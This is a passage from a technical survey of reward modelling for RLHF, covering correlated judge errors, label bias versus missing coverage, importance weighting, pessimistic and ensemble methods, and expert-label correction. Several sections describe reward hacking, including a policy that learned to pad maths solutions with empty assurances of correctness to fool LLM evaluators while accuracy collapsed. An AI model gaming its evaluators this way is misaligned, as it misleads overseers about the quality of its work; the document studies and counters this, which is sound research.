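In practice, judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of their unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from patterns of agreement, was slightly less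 accurate than a majority vote (70.7% against 72.0%).

Human panels did better in Kohli's analysis, with ten human labels worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But the analysis counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human labels, so a mistake that most people make counted as correct. The comparison therefore can't show how much error human labellers share. Kohli's test on RewardBench avoids this problem because it uses response pairs with known correct choices. On that test, the nine models were worth only 2.0 independent votes.

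### What assumptions and anchors add

Developers can learn more from the labels if they make assumptions about how errors arise. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) looks for hidden factors that affect several judges' scores at once. One version of the method requires three groups of judges whose scores are unrelated once we account for quality and the shared sources of error. The method must then identify which factor is quality, and by default it picks the one that explains the most shared variation.

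Zhao and colleagues report that CARE had up to 26.8% less error than other ways of combining judges. By default, however, it treats the strongest factor the judges share as quality. It therefore fails in the case that matters most here, because if all the judges reward a confident tone more than accuracy, it will treat tone as quality. Afrin and Shihab tried CARE with five judges of answers to school maths problems. They found no clear difference from simple averaging in the quality of the selected answers, though their test had only 120 problems.

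Zhao and colleagues suggest falling back on a small set of human ratings when the default is doubtful. Such a set is an anchor, a source of information about the target from outside the ordinary labels. An anchor does not have to be perfect, but its errors can distort the result.

Suppose a developer subtracts the anchor's score from each judge's score and treats the difference as the judge's error. If the anchor has a random error with variance τ², the same error appears in every difference. The estimated variance of the shared error is then Var(c) + τ², while disagreement among the judges is unchanged. Five judges with no shared error would seem to have a large one because the anchor was noisy.

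Afrin and Shihab prove that two anchors fix this if the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The developer computes the remainders once with each anchor and takes the covariance between the two sets, which cancels the anchors' noise. In a simulation where the true variance of the mean error was 0.625, this estimate stayed within 0.002 of it, while the estimate from a single anchor was too high by about τ².

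Real anchors are harder to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 between their scores on school maths problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two independent measures of the same quality should not be negatively correlated, so this pair appears to fail the condition on the prompts that have no exact checker. Noise in an anchor creates false alarms, while an anchor that shares the judges' bias hides real errors, because subtracting the anchor removes the bias from every remainder.

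### A three-way comparison

Expert labels are the most practical outside check for a developer who suspects that a reward model overrates, say, confident answers about drugs. The developer draws pairs of confident and hedged answers from the current policy and counts similar pairs in the training data. Ordinary labellers and experts then judge the same pairs drawn from the policy. This gives three rates at which the confident answer wins: the reward model's average predicted probability, the ordinary labellers' rate and the experts' rate.

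| Reward model and ordinary labellers | Ordinary labellers and experts | Similar pairs in training | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Differ | Few or many | Systematic label error |
| Differ | Agree | Few | Missing coverage |
| Differ | Agree | Many | Underfitting |
| Differ | Differ | Few or many | Both kinds of error |

The diagnosis in the top row is the same whether there were many similar pairs or few. If there were few, the reward model has correctly extrapolated what labellers would say, and more of their labels would only reinforce their mistake. Underfitting, in the third row, includes cases where the network cannot extract the relevant feature from the text. Training a larger model on the same labels is one way to test for it.

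The developer should count similar pairs rather than single answers, as the jargon case showed. When labellers are nearly evenly split, 1,000 comparisons determine a score gap to within about 0.12 points. With that many, a shortage of labels can't plausibly explain a reward model that is a full point away from its labellers.

Comparisons should count as "similar" only if they also match on whether the confident answer was correct, which the developer usually doesn't know. The data might contain 1,000 comparisons of confident and hedged answers about drugs, but if the confident answer was wrong in only 2% of them, just 20 are relevant to a case where the confident answer is wrong. Experts should therefore also check a random sample of the training pairs.

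A count of this kind is a simple version of a quantity that theorists use. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the error in a policy's estimated reward using the reward model's error on the labelled distribution, amplified by a coefficient for how far the policy has moved from that distribution. The bound does not cover strict violations, because it assumes that the policy never produces anything that could not have appeared in the labelled data.

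As with jargon, a reward model can reproduce the labellers' split exactly and still often disagree with individual labels. If ordinary labellers choose the confident answer 62% of the time, such a model matches a new label on only 62% of pairs, and two labellers would agree with each other on only 53%. A single disagreement between the model and a labeller is therefore very weak evidence that the model has the labellers' preferences wrong, so the comparison should use rates over many pairs.

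The possible level of agreement also depends on the material. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that people agreed less with each other on less reliable tasks, and that language models and people also agreed less on those tasks. A developer who reports agreement rates should also give the rate between labellers on the same pairs for comparison, though the example shows that a good reward model can exceed it.

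When rates are near 50%, it takes about 390 labels of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between ordinary and expert labels. A 30-point difference takes about 45. Averages can hide errors that cancel, such as when the reward model overrates confidence on drug questions and underrates it on legal ones. Splitting the results by topic helps, but each topic then needs enough labels of its own. With twenty topics and the usual 5% threshold, we should expect about one false alarm, so a surprising result is worth retesting on new pairs.

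Labellers also have to judge every pair they receive, because skipping the ones they can't assess would make them look better than they are. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) use simulations to show how badly selective responses can distort survey estimates. When people's chance of responding depended on what their answer would have been, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in at most 0.2% of simulations.

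A developer can gather further evidence by retraining the reward model with more and more ordinary labels on the suspect kind of pair. If coverage was the problem, the model's rate should move towards both the ordinary labellers' rate and the experts'. If the labels are biased, the model's rate will approach the ordinary labellers' but stay away from the experts'.

The gap a reward model ends at matters more than the direction it moves during training. Suppose the target gap is −0.5 and the label-implied gap is +0.5. A model that starts at 0 moves away from the target. One that starts at 1.5 moves closer, which looks like success, but it still ends 1 point too high. If adding labels changes neither comparison, underfitting is the likely cause. This test requires adding labels on the suspect kind of pair, since more labels on other kinds could leave a coverage gap untouched and produce the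 same flat curve.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy into parts

The comparison above works on one kind of pair at a time. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to divide up a model's overall loss of accuracy when it moves from a training distribution P to a target distribution Q. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average loss on input x under the labels of each distribution. The method uses a third, shared distribution S, which favours inputs that are common in both:

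s(x) ∝ p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The total increase in loss is then the sum of

- average of R_P over S − average of R_P over P (more of the harder familiar inputs),
- average of R_Q − R_P over S (a changed relation between inputs and labels),
- average of R_Q over Q − average of R_Q over S (rare or new inputs).

The developer estimates these terms by training a classifier to tell which distribution an input came from, and gives the most weight to inputs whose source the classifier can't identify.

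Cai and colleagues tried this on models that predict from census data whether a person has a job. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under lost about 17 percentage points of accuracy on the general population, and the method attributed nearly all of the loss to new inputs. Retraining with more people of all ages raised accuracy on that population from 66% to 73%.

For a reward model, P would be the training pairs with their ordinary labels, and Q would be pairs written by the current policy. What the method can detect depends on who labels the pairs in Q. If ordinary labellers label them, the changed-relation term should be close to zero, because the same sort of people are judging the same sort of pairs. The new-inputs term reflects missing coverage, though it also rises if the policy's answers are harder to tell apart. Systematic label error does not appear in any term, because both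 sets of labels contain it.

If experts label the pairs in Q, the changed-relation term compares their labels with those of ordinary labellers on covered inputs, so systematic label error should appear in that term. The new-inputs term then mixes missing coverage with any mistakes ordinary labellers would have made on the new pairs. The analysis is therefore worth running twice, once with expert labels and once with ordinary ones.

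Even with expert labels, the changed-relation term is an average, so a lower loss on some pairs can offset the effect of bias on others. This can happen if experts are more consistent than ordinary labellers, which lowers the loss on pairs where the reward model is right. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends this type of analysis by searching for subgroups with large losses, which makes this offsetting less likely to go unnoticed.

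The choice of inputs is a bigger problem. A classifier that sees the full text may recognise the policy's responses almost perfectly, which leaves very little shared distribution. Cai and colleagues allow a list of features to replace the full input, but the diagnosis then depends on which features are listed. In another of their examples, they left education out of the data. A model trained in West Virginia had an accuracy of 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a changed relation between inputs and labels, but adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

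The equivalent mistake with a reward model would be to leave whether a confident answer is correct off the feature list. A shortage of confident wrong answers in the training data could then look like label error. Running the analysis with ordinary labels on both sides is a partial check. If the changed-relation term is clearly above zero even though the labellers and instructions haven't changed, the feature list is probably missing something relevant.

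Using features learned by a neural network does not reliably solve this problem. In a test on satellite images, Cai and colleagues examined a network trained to make old and new images look alike in its internal features. The training moved loss from one term to the other. The loss attributed to changed inputs was 1.7 points, compared with 7.4 for an ordinary network, but the loss attributed to a changed relation was 5.3 points instead of roughly zero.

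Tigre and Souto adapted the method to language models that imitate survey respondents. They distinguish a panel that represents the wrong people from one that gives the wrong answers for the right people. Reweighting can help with the first problem if there is enough overlap, but it can't fix the second, which requires data from real respondents.

### Experts can be biased too

An obvious objection to all this is that experts have biases of their own. If r_exp is the reward that unlimited expert labels would imply, then

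r_lab − r* = (r_lab − r_exp) + (r_exp − r*).

The three-way comparison measures only the difference between ordinary labellers and experts. If experts share the ordinary labellers' liking for confident answers, that difference is too small and the comparison misses some or all of the error. If experts have a different bias, such as a fondness for jargon, the comparison can show an error in the ordinary labels where there is none. Collecting more labels from both groups does not help, because it doesn't change either group's bias.

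Random mistakes by experts matter much less here than in the covariance analysis, because the comparison uses averages, and occasional mistakes weaken an average preference without reversing it.

How damaging the objection is depends on the question. On a factual matter such as a drug dose, experts can cite a source that someone else can check. They can have other biases, as long as they don't make the same mistake as ordinary labellers on the feature being tested. A developer can help them avoid that mistake by giving them reference material, or by rewriting both answers in the same tone before they judge the content. For mathematics, an exact checker can replace the expert.

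Subjective questions are harder. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examined responses that experts typically rated as dismissive. In 48% of these conversations, at least one crowdworker thought the response validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. This figure depends partly on how many crowdworkers judged each conversation, since having more of them makes it more likely that at least one dissents. The crowdworkers were mistaken only if the developers want the experts' idea of empathy rather than an ordinary reader's.

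Experts also disagree with each other. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats their disagreement in subjective evaluation as part of what researchers should study, rather than noise to remove. In such cases, developers have to decide whose standard they want before expert labels can define the target.

Using two expert sources makes the test more convincing. If pharmacists and an independent check against a drug database both reject answers that ordinary labellers prefer, a sceptic has to explain why both would make a mistake that ordinary labellers avoid. This could happen if, for example, the pharmacists rely on the database and it is out of date, but the developer can investigate a specific explanation like that.

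## Remedies for missing coverage

Developers can respond to missing coverage by collecting labels where coverage is missing or by making better use of the labels they have. Both approaches aim to reduce the recovery error, r̂ − r_lab, but neither corrects systematic label error.

Suppose the labellers at two companies make the same choices. At the first, the developers want what the labellers prefer, so the target reward is r_lab. At the second, the labellers overvalue confidence, and the target is r*. Both companies have the same comparisons, unlabelled text and policy, and they would get the same answers if they bought more labels. A method that uses only these things must therefore produce the same reward model at both. If the method works perfectly, that model is r_lab, which is wrong for the second company. To do better, a method needs other information, such as a rule the developers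 write or a set of known answers.

### Labels where the policy goes

The most direct remedy is to label the policy's own responses. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the current policy writes two responses to a new prompt, a labeller chooses one, and the developers add the pair to the dataset. They then refit the reward model and update the policy before repeating the process. The range of labelled responses therefore shifts as the policy changes. With a fixed dataset, by contrast, coverage limits how efficiently the policy can learn, as *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), developers have used such loops for Claude and the Llama models.

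*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system that adds a batch of labels in each round. Training on a new batch consistently improved the reward model's performance on that batch, while its performance on earlier batches stayed level or rose slightly. We would expect this if each batch covered kinds of response that the earlier ones had missed. But performance here means agreement with the labels, so the same pattern would appear if all the labellers shared a bias.

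In the standard loop, labellers see whatever the policy happens to write, so they rarely see an uncommon kind of response until optimisation has made it common. Developers can instead choose which pairs to label. In one version, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses as a baseline, they sample up to 200 outputs from the current policy, add some from a trusted policy, and form all possible pairs. Labellers then judge the pairs on which several reward models disagree most. The evidence for this method in language models is discouraging. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment in which choosing pairs by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

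Developers who already suspect a particular feature can collect labels on pairs that isolate it, without using disagreement to choose the pairs. In the earlier example, the hundred ordinary labels on the conflicting pair in world A served this purpose.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) automated the construction of such pairs in *RRM*. They first proved a general version of the world A problem. If quality is perfectly correlated with a feature that has nothing to do with the prompt, such as length or bold type, the labels cannot show whether that feature influenced the choices. They then built new pairs using responses from other prompts. If the prompt is about tax, an answer written for it is labeled better than an answer written for a recipe prompt, and two answers from unrelated prompts are labeled a tie. These labels follow from a rule, so nobody has to judge the pairs. Off-topic answers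 can also be long or well formatted, so a reward model that relies on such features will get many of the new pairs wrong and must rely on them less to fit the labels.

The researchers began with 700,000 comparisons. They sampled the artificial pairs and added those that an ordinary reward model clearly got wrong, for a total of 2.4 million. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It improved most on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning questions, from 94.6% to 90.6%. With best-of-8 selection, the average length of the chosen answer fell from 3,072 to 1,770 characters.

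The rule adds information that doesn't come from the labels, so this method could in principle correct some label error. But the rule applies only to pairs with an off-topic answer, and the original comparisons keep their labels. A flexible reward model can learn to give no credit for confidence in off-topic answers while still giving it as much credit as the labellers do in on-topic answers.

### Reweighting the labels that exist

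Importance weighting tries to correct for the policy's drift without new labels. Suppose the labelled pairs come from a distribution p and the policy now produces pairs from a distribution q. The average loss on the policy's pairs is

Σ q(z) · loss(z) = Σ p(z) · [q(z)/p(z)] · loss(z).

Developers can therefore estimate it from the old pairs by multiplying the loss on each pair z by the weight q(z)/p(z). Here z includes the prompt, both responses and the label. The probability of the prompt is the same in p and q, and so is the probability that labellers prefer the winner, so both cancel. This leaves

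w = [π(winner|x) · π(loser|x)] / [π_ref(winner|x) · π_ref(loser|x)],

which the developers can calculate from the current policy π and the starting model π_ref. The label term cancels because the method assumes that the same labellers would judge the new pairs. Weighting therefore estimates what those labellers would say about the policy's responses, including any bias they have.

If a kind of pair has no chance of appearing in the labelled data, p is zero, so the weight is undefined and there is no labelled example to apply it to. If the kind is merely rare, the weight is defined but the estimate is unstable. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 labelled pairs are of a kind that makes up half of the policy's current output. Those 10 get a weight of 500 each, and the rest get about 0.5. The whole dataset then has an effective sample size of about 40 equally weighted labels, by a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw².

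Optimisation makes extreme weights likely. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the weight of a single response is, up to a constant, e^(r̂/β), the same factor that appears in the formula for the best KL-penalised policy. A gap of a few points in score can therefore give one response hundreds of times the weight of another.

Ackermann and colleagues tested importance weighting on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot requests. A large reward model supplied the labels and also judged the final policies, so the labels had no systematic error and the experiment isolates recovery error. They trained the policy on 100,000 samples, refitted a smaller reward model with importance weights, and repeated this for three stages in total. At each stage they also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting model. The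 table gives the percentage of responses that beat a reference response.

| Task and language model | Standard training | Reweighted, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

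The procedure helped in every case, but most of the gain may come from moving the reference point of the KL penalty rather than from the weights. In a separate comparison with Pythia 1B, standard training won 59.6% of the time. Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and adding the reweighted reward models raised it to 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. These are single runs, and the same two-stage method scored 74.4% in another of the paper's comparisons, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

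The weights were also nearly equal. Raw weights for text are enormous. If a policy makes every token in two 100-token responses 10% more likely, the pair's weight is about 190 million. Ackermann and colleagues therefore used a version of the ratio that cannot exceed 10, then raised it to the power 0.001. By their formula, no pair could weigh more than 1.002, and a pair that the policy had made 10^43 times less likely would still weigh 0.91. The experiment thus tested a mild discount on responses that the policy had become far less likely to produce, which is much weaker than the full correction in the theory.

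Even the full correction would not change a reward model that already matches the labellers on every kind of pair. Weights matter when the reward model cannot fit every pair well, because they make it more accurate on the responses the policy now writes and less accurate on others.

### How thin coverage makes poor answers look good

Methods that accept the existing coverage need a way to keep its gaps from misleading optimisation. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, explain why chance errors in thinly covered areas do so much harm. If a poor answer is worth 1 point less than a good one, it still wins 27% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula. Thousands of comparisons would average this out, but a thinly covered kind of answer may have only one. If labellers compare each of 20 poor kinds of answer once with a good one, there is a 99.8% chance that at least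 one poor kind wins, and optimisation will then favour it.

Rashidinejad and Tian call this Type I reward hacking. They construct cases with three possible answers in which the best answer is well covered and a poor one is not. In these cases, several popular methods have at least a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 points of reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. One is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model but still implies a score for every answer. In Type II reward hacking, a good answer loses its few comparisons by chance, and training makes a good initial policy worse.

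Keeping the policy close to its starting model does not prevent either type. Developers often train the reward model on comparisons of responses that other models wrote, so a policy can stay close to its starting model and still favour kinds of answers that have few labels.

The usual remedy is pessimism, which scores an uncertain answer at the low end of what the data allow. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, look for the policy that does best against the least favourable reward function that still fits the labels well. They illustrate the benefit with three responses, a, b and c, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single label marking a as better than b. DPO's loss is lowest when b has zero probability, no matter how the rest is divided between a and c, so the policy may write c half the time although nobody labelled it. In practice, the pessimistic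 method is the DPO loss plus a term that raises the probability of preferred responses in the data. In this example, it puts all the probability on a.

Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER, uses a similar worst-case reward but replaces the KL penalty with a form of entropy adjusted for response length. They prove that its shortfall against any competing policy shrinks as one over the square root of the number of labels and grows with the square of a coefficient that is large when the labels cover that policy poorly. The method can therefore match the best well-covered policy, but it may miss a better one that the labels cover poorly.

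One remedy for Type II errors is to let each label drift during training towards the model's current prediction. A rare pair moves the model only slightly at each step, so its label catches up with the model's prediction and the pair stops having any effect. A common pair moves the model to the labellers' observed preference rate before the label can drift far.

They tested the combined method on versions of Llama 3 8B, using a language model to judge the answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. With about 7,000 comparisons of other models' responses, the length-adjusted win rate was 31.5%, against 18.5% for DPO. In three other settings, the advantage was 4.5 to 6.3 points. Pessimism is not the only possible reason for these gains, since SimPO, which also adjusts for length but has no pessimistic term, reached 25.4% in the first setting.

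Both sets of proofs assume that labellers choose according to the target reward. If labellers are biased, the proofs still hold with r_lab in place of r*, but they then guarantee that the policy does well by the labellers' standard.

### Lowering scores where reward models disagree

Pessimism needs a measure of uncertainty, and developers often get one by training several reward models, called an ensemble. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that includes several common ways of combining their scores:

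r̃ = −β · log( average of e^(−r/β) over the reward models ),

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. When β is very large this is the ordinary mean, and as β approaches zero it becomes the lowest score. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

For instance, five reward models might all give response A a score of 2 but score response B at 5, 4, 3, 1 and −1. B has the higher mean, 2.4, but its pessimistic score with β = 1 is only 0.46, so A ranks higher. If all five models overrate a response by 3 points, the formula's result is also 3 points too high, because measuring disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the models share.

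In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the classic test of reward model ensembles. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On data like their training data, the 25 were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. But in summarisation and dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time, so the labels had not determined the scores of the responses that selection favours.

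Ensembles of five reward models did better than single models. With the largest reward models on Reddit summaries, the responses selected by a single model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, as judged by a still larger reward model. The figure rose to 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble from five runs. Models that share a pretraining run share more of their errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. This may also explain why choosing pairs by disagreement did no better than chance in the 2022 experiment.

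Some errors survived even in the more diverse ensembles. After reinforcement learning, about half of the dialogue responses contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the labelled data. Labellers showed no obvious preference for lists, so this looks like a recovery error that all the reward models shared. Summaries also doubled in length, but labellers had slightly preferred longer ones, so that error may have come from the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves the policy to regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

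Judges from different companies can also fail together. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on school maths problems without an answer key. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would say yes when asked whether the answer was correct. When the model evaluated itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

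Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators from different model families. The reward became smoother, but the same collapse followed. Averaging log-probabilities gives a single low estimate considerable influence. If three evaluators put the chance of a correct answer at 99% and one puts it at 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had put it at 31%. So the policy evidently found solutions that most of the evaluators rated as likely to be correct. Showing the evaluator the correct answer gave it information that averaging could not supply. Doing so on 10% of the prompts kept accuracy stable, and even 1% prevented most of the decline.

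An alternative is to measure how unfamiliar a response is, which can work even when all the reward models extrapolate alike. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the base model. If the prediction is poor, the response is probably unusual, and the method lowers its score before best-of-n selection. In tests on maths problems, predicting the reward model's features worked much better than the traditional approach of predicting those of a random network. But a response can be typical of the base model and still be unlike those that labellers have judged, so the method can fail to lower a score that few labels support.

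Pessimism can also make reward hacking worse. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained more conservatively on a fixed dataset hacked the reward more when they later trained online against a learned reward.

### Carrying labels over to a new domain

Developers sometimes have many labels in one domain, such as English, and none in another, such as Korean. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses unlabelled text from the new domain to adapt the reward model. Its method, DIAL, trains a critic to identify the domain of a text from the reward model's internal features. It also trains the reward model to produce features that don't reveal the domain to the critic, while still predicting the original labels. If this succeeds, a good Korean answer has similar features to a good English one and gets a similar score.

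The theory behind the method gives a bound:

error in new domain ≤ error in old domain + (K/2) · W.

W measures the distance between the two domains' input distributions, and K limits how quickly the score can change between nearby inputs. The table compares DIAL with a reward model trained only on the old domain's labels and one trained on labels from the new domain. The first three rows give accuracy, and the last gives rank correlation with human scores.

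| Transfer | Old labels only | DIAL | New-domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English posts to Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal rewrites to original posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten safety examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Essay fragments to whole essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL did as well as new labels on the translations, which differed only in language. On whole essays, it recovered little of the improvement that new labels gave. Judging an essay probably depends on qualities that a fragment lacks, and feature matching cannot supply labels for those qualities.

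Wu and Choudhury also treated the policy's latest responses as a new domain and adapted the reward model after each round of training. On prompts that the policy should either answer or refuse, true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model.

The main risk is matching the wrong things between domains. In an example from Wu and Choudhury, the reward model must pick the odd item out. The odd item is a vegetable among fruits in the old domain and a fruit among vegetables in the new one. The reward model could match old fruits with new vegetables and learn to pick whatever is not a fruit, which fails in the new domain. Forcing features to stay the same can also hurt performance. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which studies strong models trained on weaker models' labels, found that keeping a reward model's features close to the pretrained ones helped up to a point, but very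 strong constraints kept it from learning the task.

The bound also assumes that one true reward applies in both domains and that the old labels follow it. If English-speaking labellers favour confident answers, a reward model that transfers perfectly will favour confident answers in Korean too. If Korean speakers have different preferences, the reward model will not even match the labels they would give.

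### Staying near the data

Developers can also keep the policy away from responses that the reward model has no basis for scoring. For example, in best-of-n selection, the system could abstain by discarding candidates of a kind that is rare in the labelled data and returning an ordinary response from the starting model if none remain. This avoids extrapolation but gives up any unfamiliar answer that is better than the familiar ones. It does not address biased labels, because they concern familiar answers. In world B of the earlier example, labellers had judged the misleading pair 1,000 times, so no reasonable threshold for rarity would exclude it.

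The KL penalty works differently because it applies to every response. It measures distance from the starting model, so it keeps the policy near the labelled data only if the labelled responses came from that model. It also limits the damage from any error in the score, whatever the cause, because a larger penalty coefficient β reduces how much a score gap between two responses changes the policy's odds of producing one over the other.

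In both world A, where labels were missing, and world B, where they were biased, the reward model scored the confident wrong answer 0.62 points above the hedged correct one. Optimisation multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one by 3.5 with a penalty weight of β = 0.5, and by only 1.4 with β = 2. The policy still moves in the wrong direction with the larger penalty, because the penalty does not change the score. A larger penalty also limits the benefit of a correct score. If the reward model matched the target, the odds of the correct answer would rise 81-fold with β = 0.5 but only threefold with β = 2.

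## Remedies for systematic label error

Correcting systematic label error requires a standard from outside the ordinary labels, such as a small set of expert labels, a decision that some feature deserves no credit, or a written list of good and bad behaviours. Developers can also improve the labels themselves by giving labellers a checker or better evidence. A larger KL penalty does not correct this kind of error.

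### Correcting many cheap labels with a few expert ones

A few hundred expert labels may be enough to estimate the error in a large set of cheap labels. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference.

In world B of the earlier example, ordinary labellers chose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one 65% of the time, while experts would do so 10% of the time. Suppose a developer has ordinary labels on 10,000 such pairs, and experts also judge a random sample of 100. In the sample, 67% of the ordinary labels and 11% of the expert labels favour the wrong answer. The corrected estimate of the experts' rate is

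11% + (65% − 67%) = 9%.

The bracket adjusts for a sample that happened to contain slightly more tempting pairs than usual. Its average over random samples is zero, so the estimate is right on average however biased the ordinary labellers are. The adjustment reduces noise only if ordinary and expert labels are correlated across pairs, so statisticians multiply the bracket by a weight λ, usually between 0 and 1.

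Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, apply the same correction to every step of training. A training step changes the model's parameters according to a gradient, which is an average over examples. With n expert-labelled examples and N cheaply labelled ones, they use

g = g_expert(n) + λ · [g_cheap(N) − g_cheap(n)].

The cheap labels can come from ordinary labellers or from an AI judge. In their analysis, the best weight is

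λ = N/(N + n) · σ²/(σ² + σ_e²),

where σ² measures how much the expert gradient varies between examples, and σ_e² measures how much the gap between the two gradients varies. If the cheap labels distort every example's gradient in the same way, σ_e² is zero, however large the distortion. A constant bias is therefore cheap to correct, while one that affects only some examples takes more expert labels.

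### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

Adding cheap labels can reduce the error of the unbiased correction only so far. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *ABC-Align* that the squared error is always at least S/n, where S measures what the cheap labels fail to predict about the expert labels. They also cite a proof that, if the AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, unbiased correction can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

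ABC-Align accepts some bias in exchange for less noise. Its gradient is

g = g_cheap(n) + a · [g_expert(n) − g_cheap(n)] + b · [g_cheap(N) − g_cheap(n)].

Setting a = 1 gives the unbiased method, and setting a = 0 and b = 1 uses only cheap labels. The weight b affects the noise but not the bias. With unlimited cheap labels, the best value of a and the resulting error are

a* = B² / (B² + S/n), error = a* · S/n.

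B is the distance between the average gradient under cheap labels and the average gradient under expert labels, so it measures the cheap labels' bias. S is the variance across examples of the part of the expert gradient that the cheap gradient on the same example does not predict. n is the number of expert-labelled examples in the training step. The error is the average squared distance between the gradient used and the true gradient.

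The table works through the case S = 1 and B = 0.1.

| Expert labels, n | a* | Error with a* | Error of unbiased method | Error with cheap labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.0091 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.000099 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

With 100 expert labels, the error is half that of the unbiased method, but with 10,000 the two methods are almost identical. The weight is one half when the bias B equals √(S/n), the typical noise in the expert correction.

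A reward model can still be poor when the error in each step is low. When a = 0.5, half of the cheap labels' bias remains in every step, always in the same direction, while noise from fresh examples averages out over many steps. A flexible reward model trained with a constant a learns a mixture of the two kinds of label. In world B with a = 0.5, the predicted share for the wrong answer is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 65% = 37.5%. The correct answer scores higher, but by 0.51 points instead of 2.20. If a is below about 0.27, the wrong answer scores higher. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that this bias persists while a stays below 1 and propose a variant that removes it over time.

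ABC-Align was tested by training the scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter language model on Skywork Reward Preference, a public dataset of about 80,000 comparisons. A small share of the pairs kept their recorded labels, which were treated as correct. In the main experiments, the remaining pairs had 5–20% of their recorded labels reversed at random, which is noise rather than systematic error. With 20% reversed and only 1% of the pairs treated as correct, ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy on held-out pairs, against 70% for the unbiased method and 64% for training on that 1% alone.

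A more relevant test used cheap labels from weaker reward models, which disagreed with the recorded preferences mainly over style, such as length and formatting. About 3,900 pairs kept their recorded labels. In the table, agreement is how often the cheap labels matched the recorded preferences, and the other columns give accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Cheap labeller | Agreement | Recorded labels only | Both kinds pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
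|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Random scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

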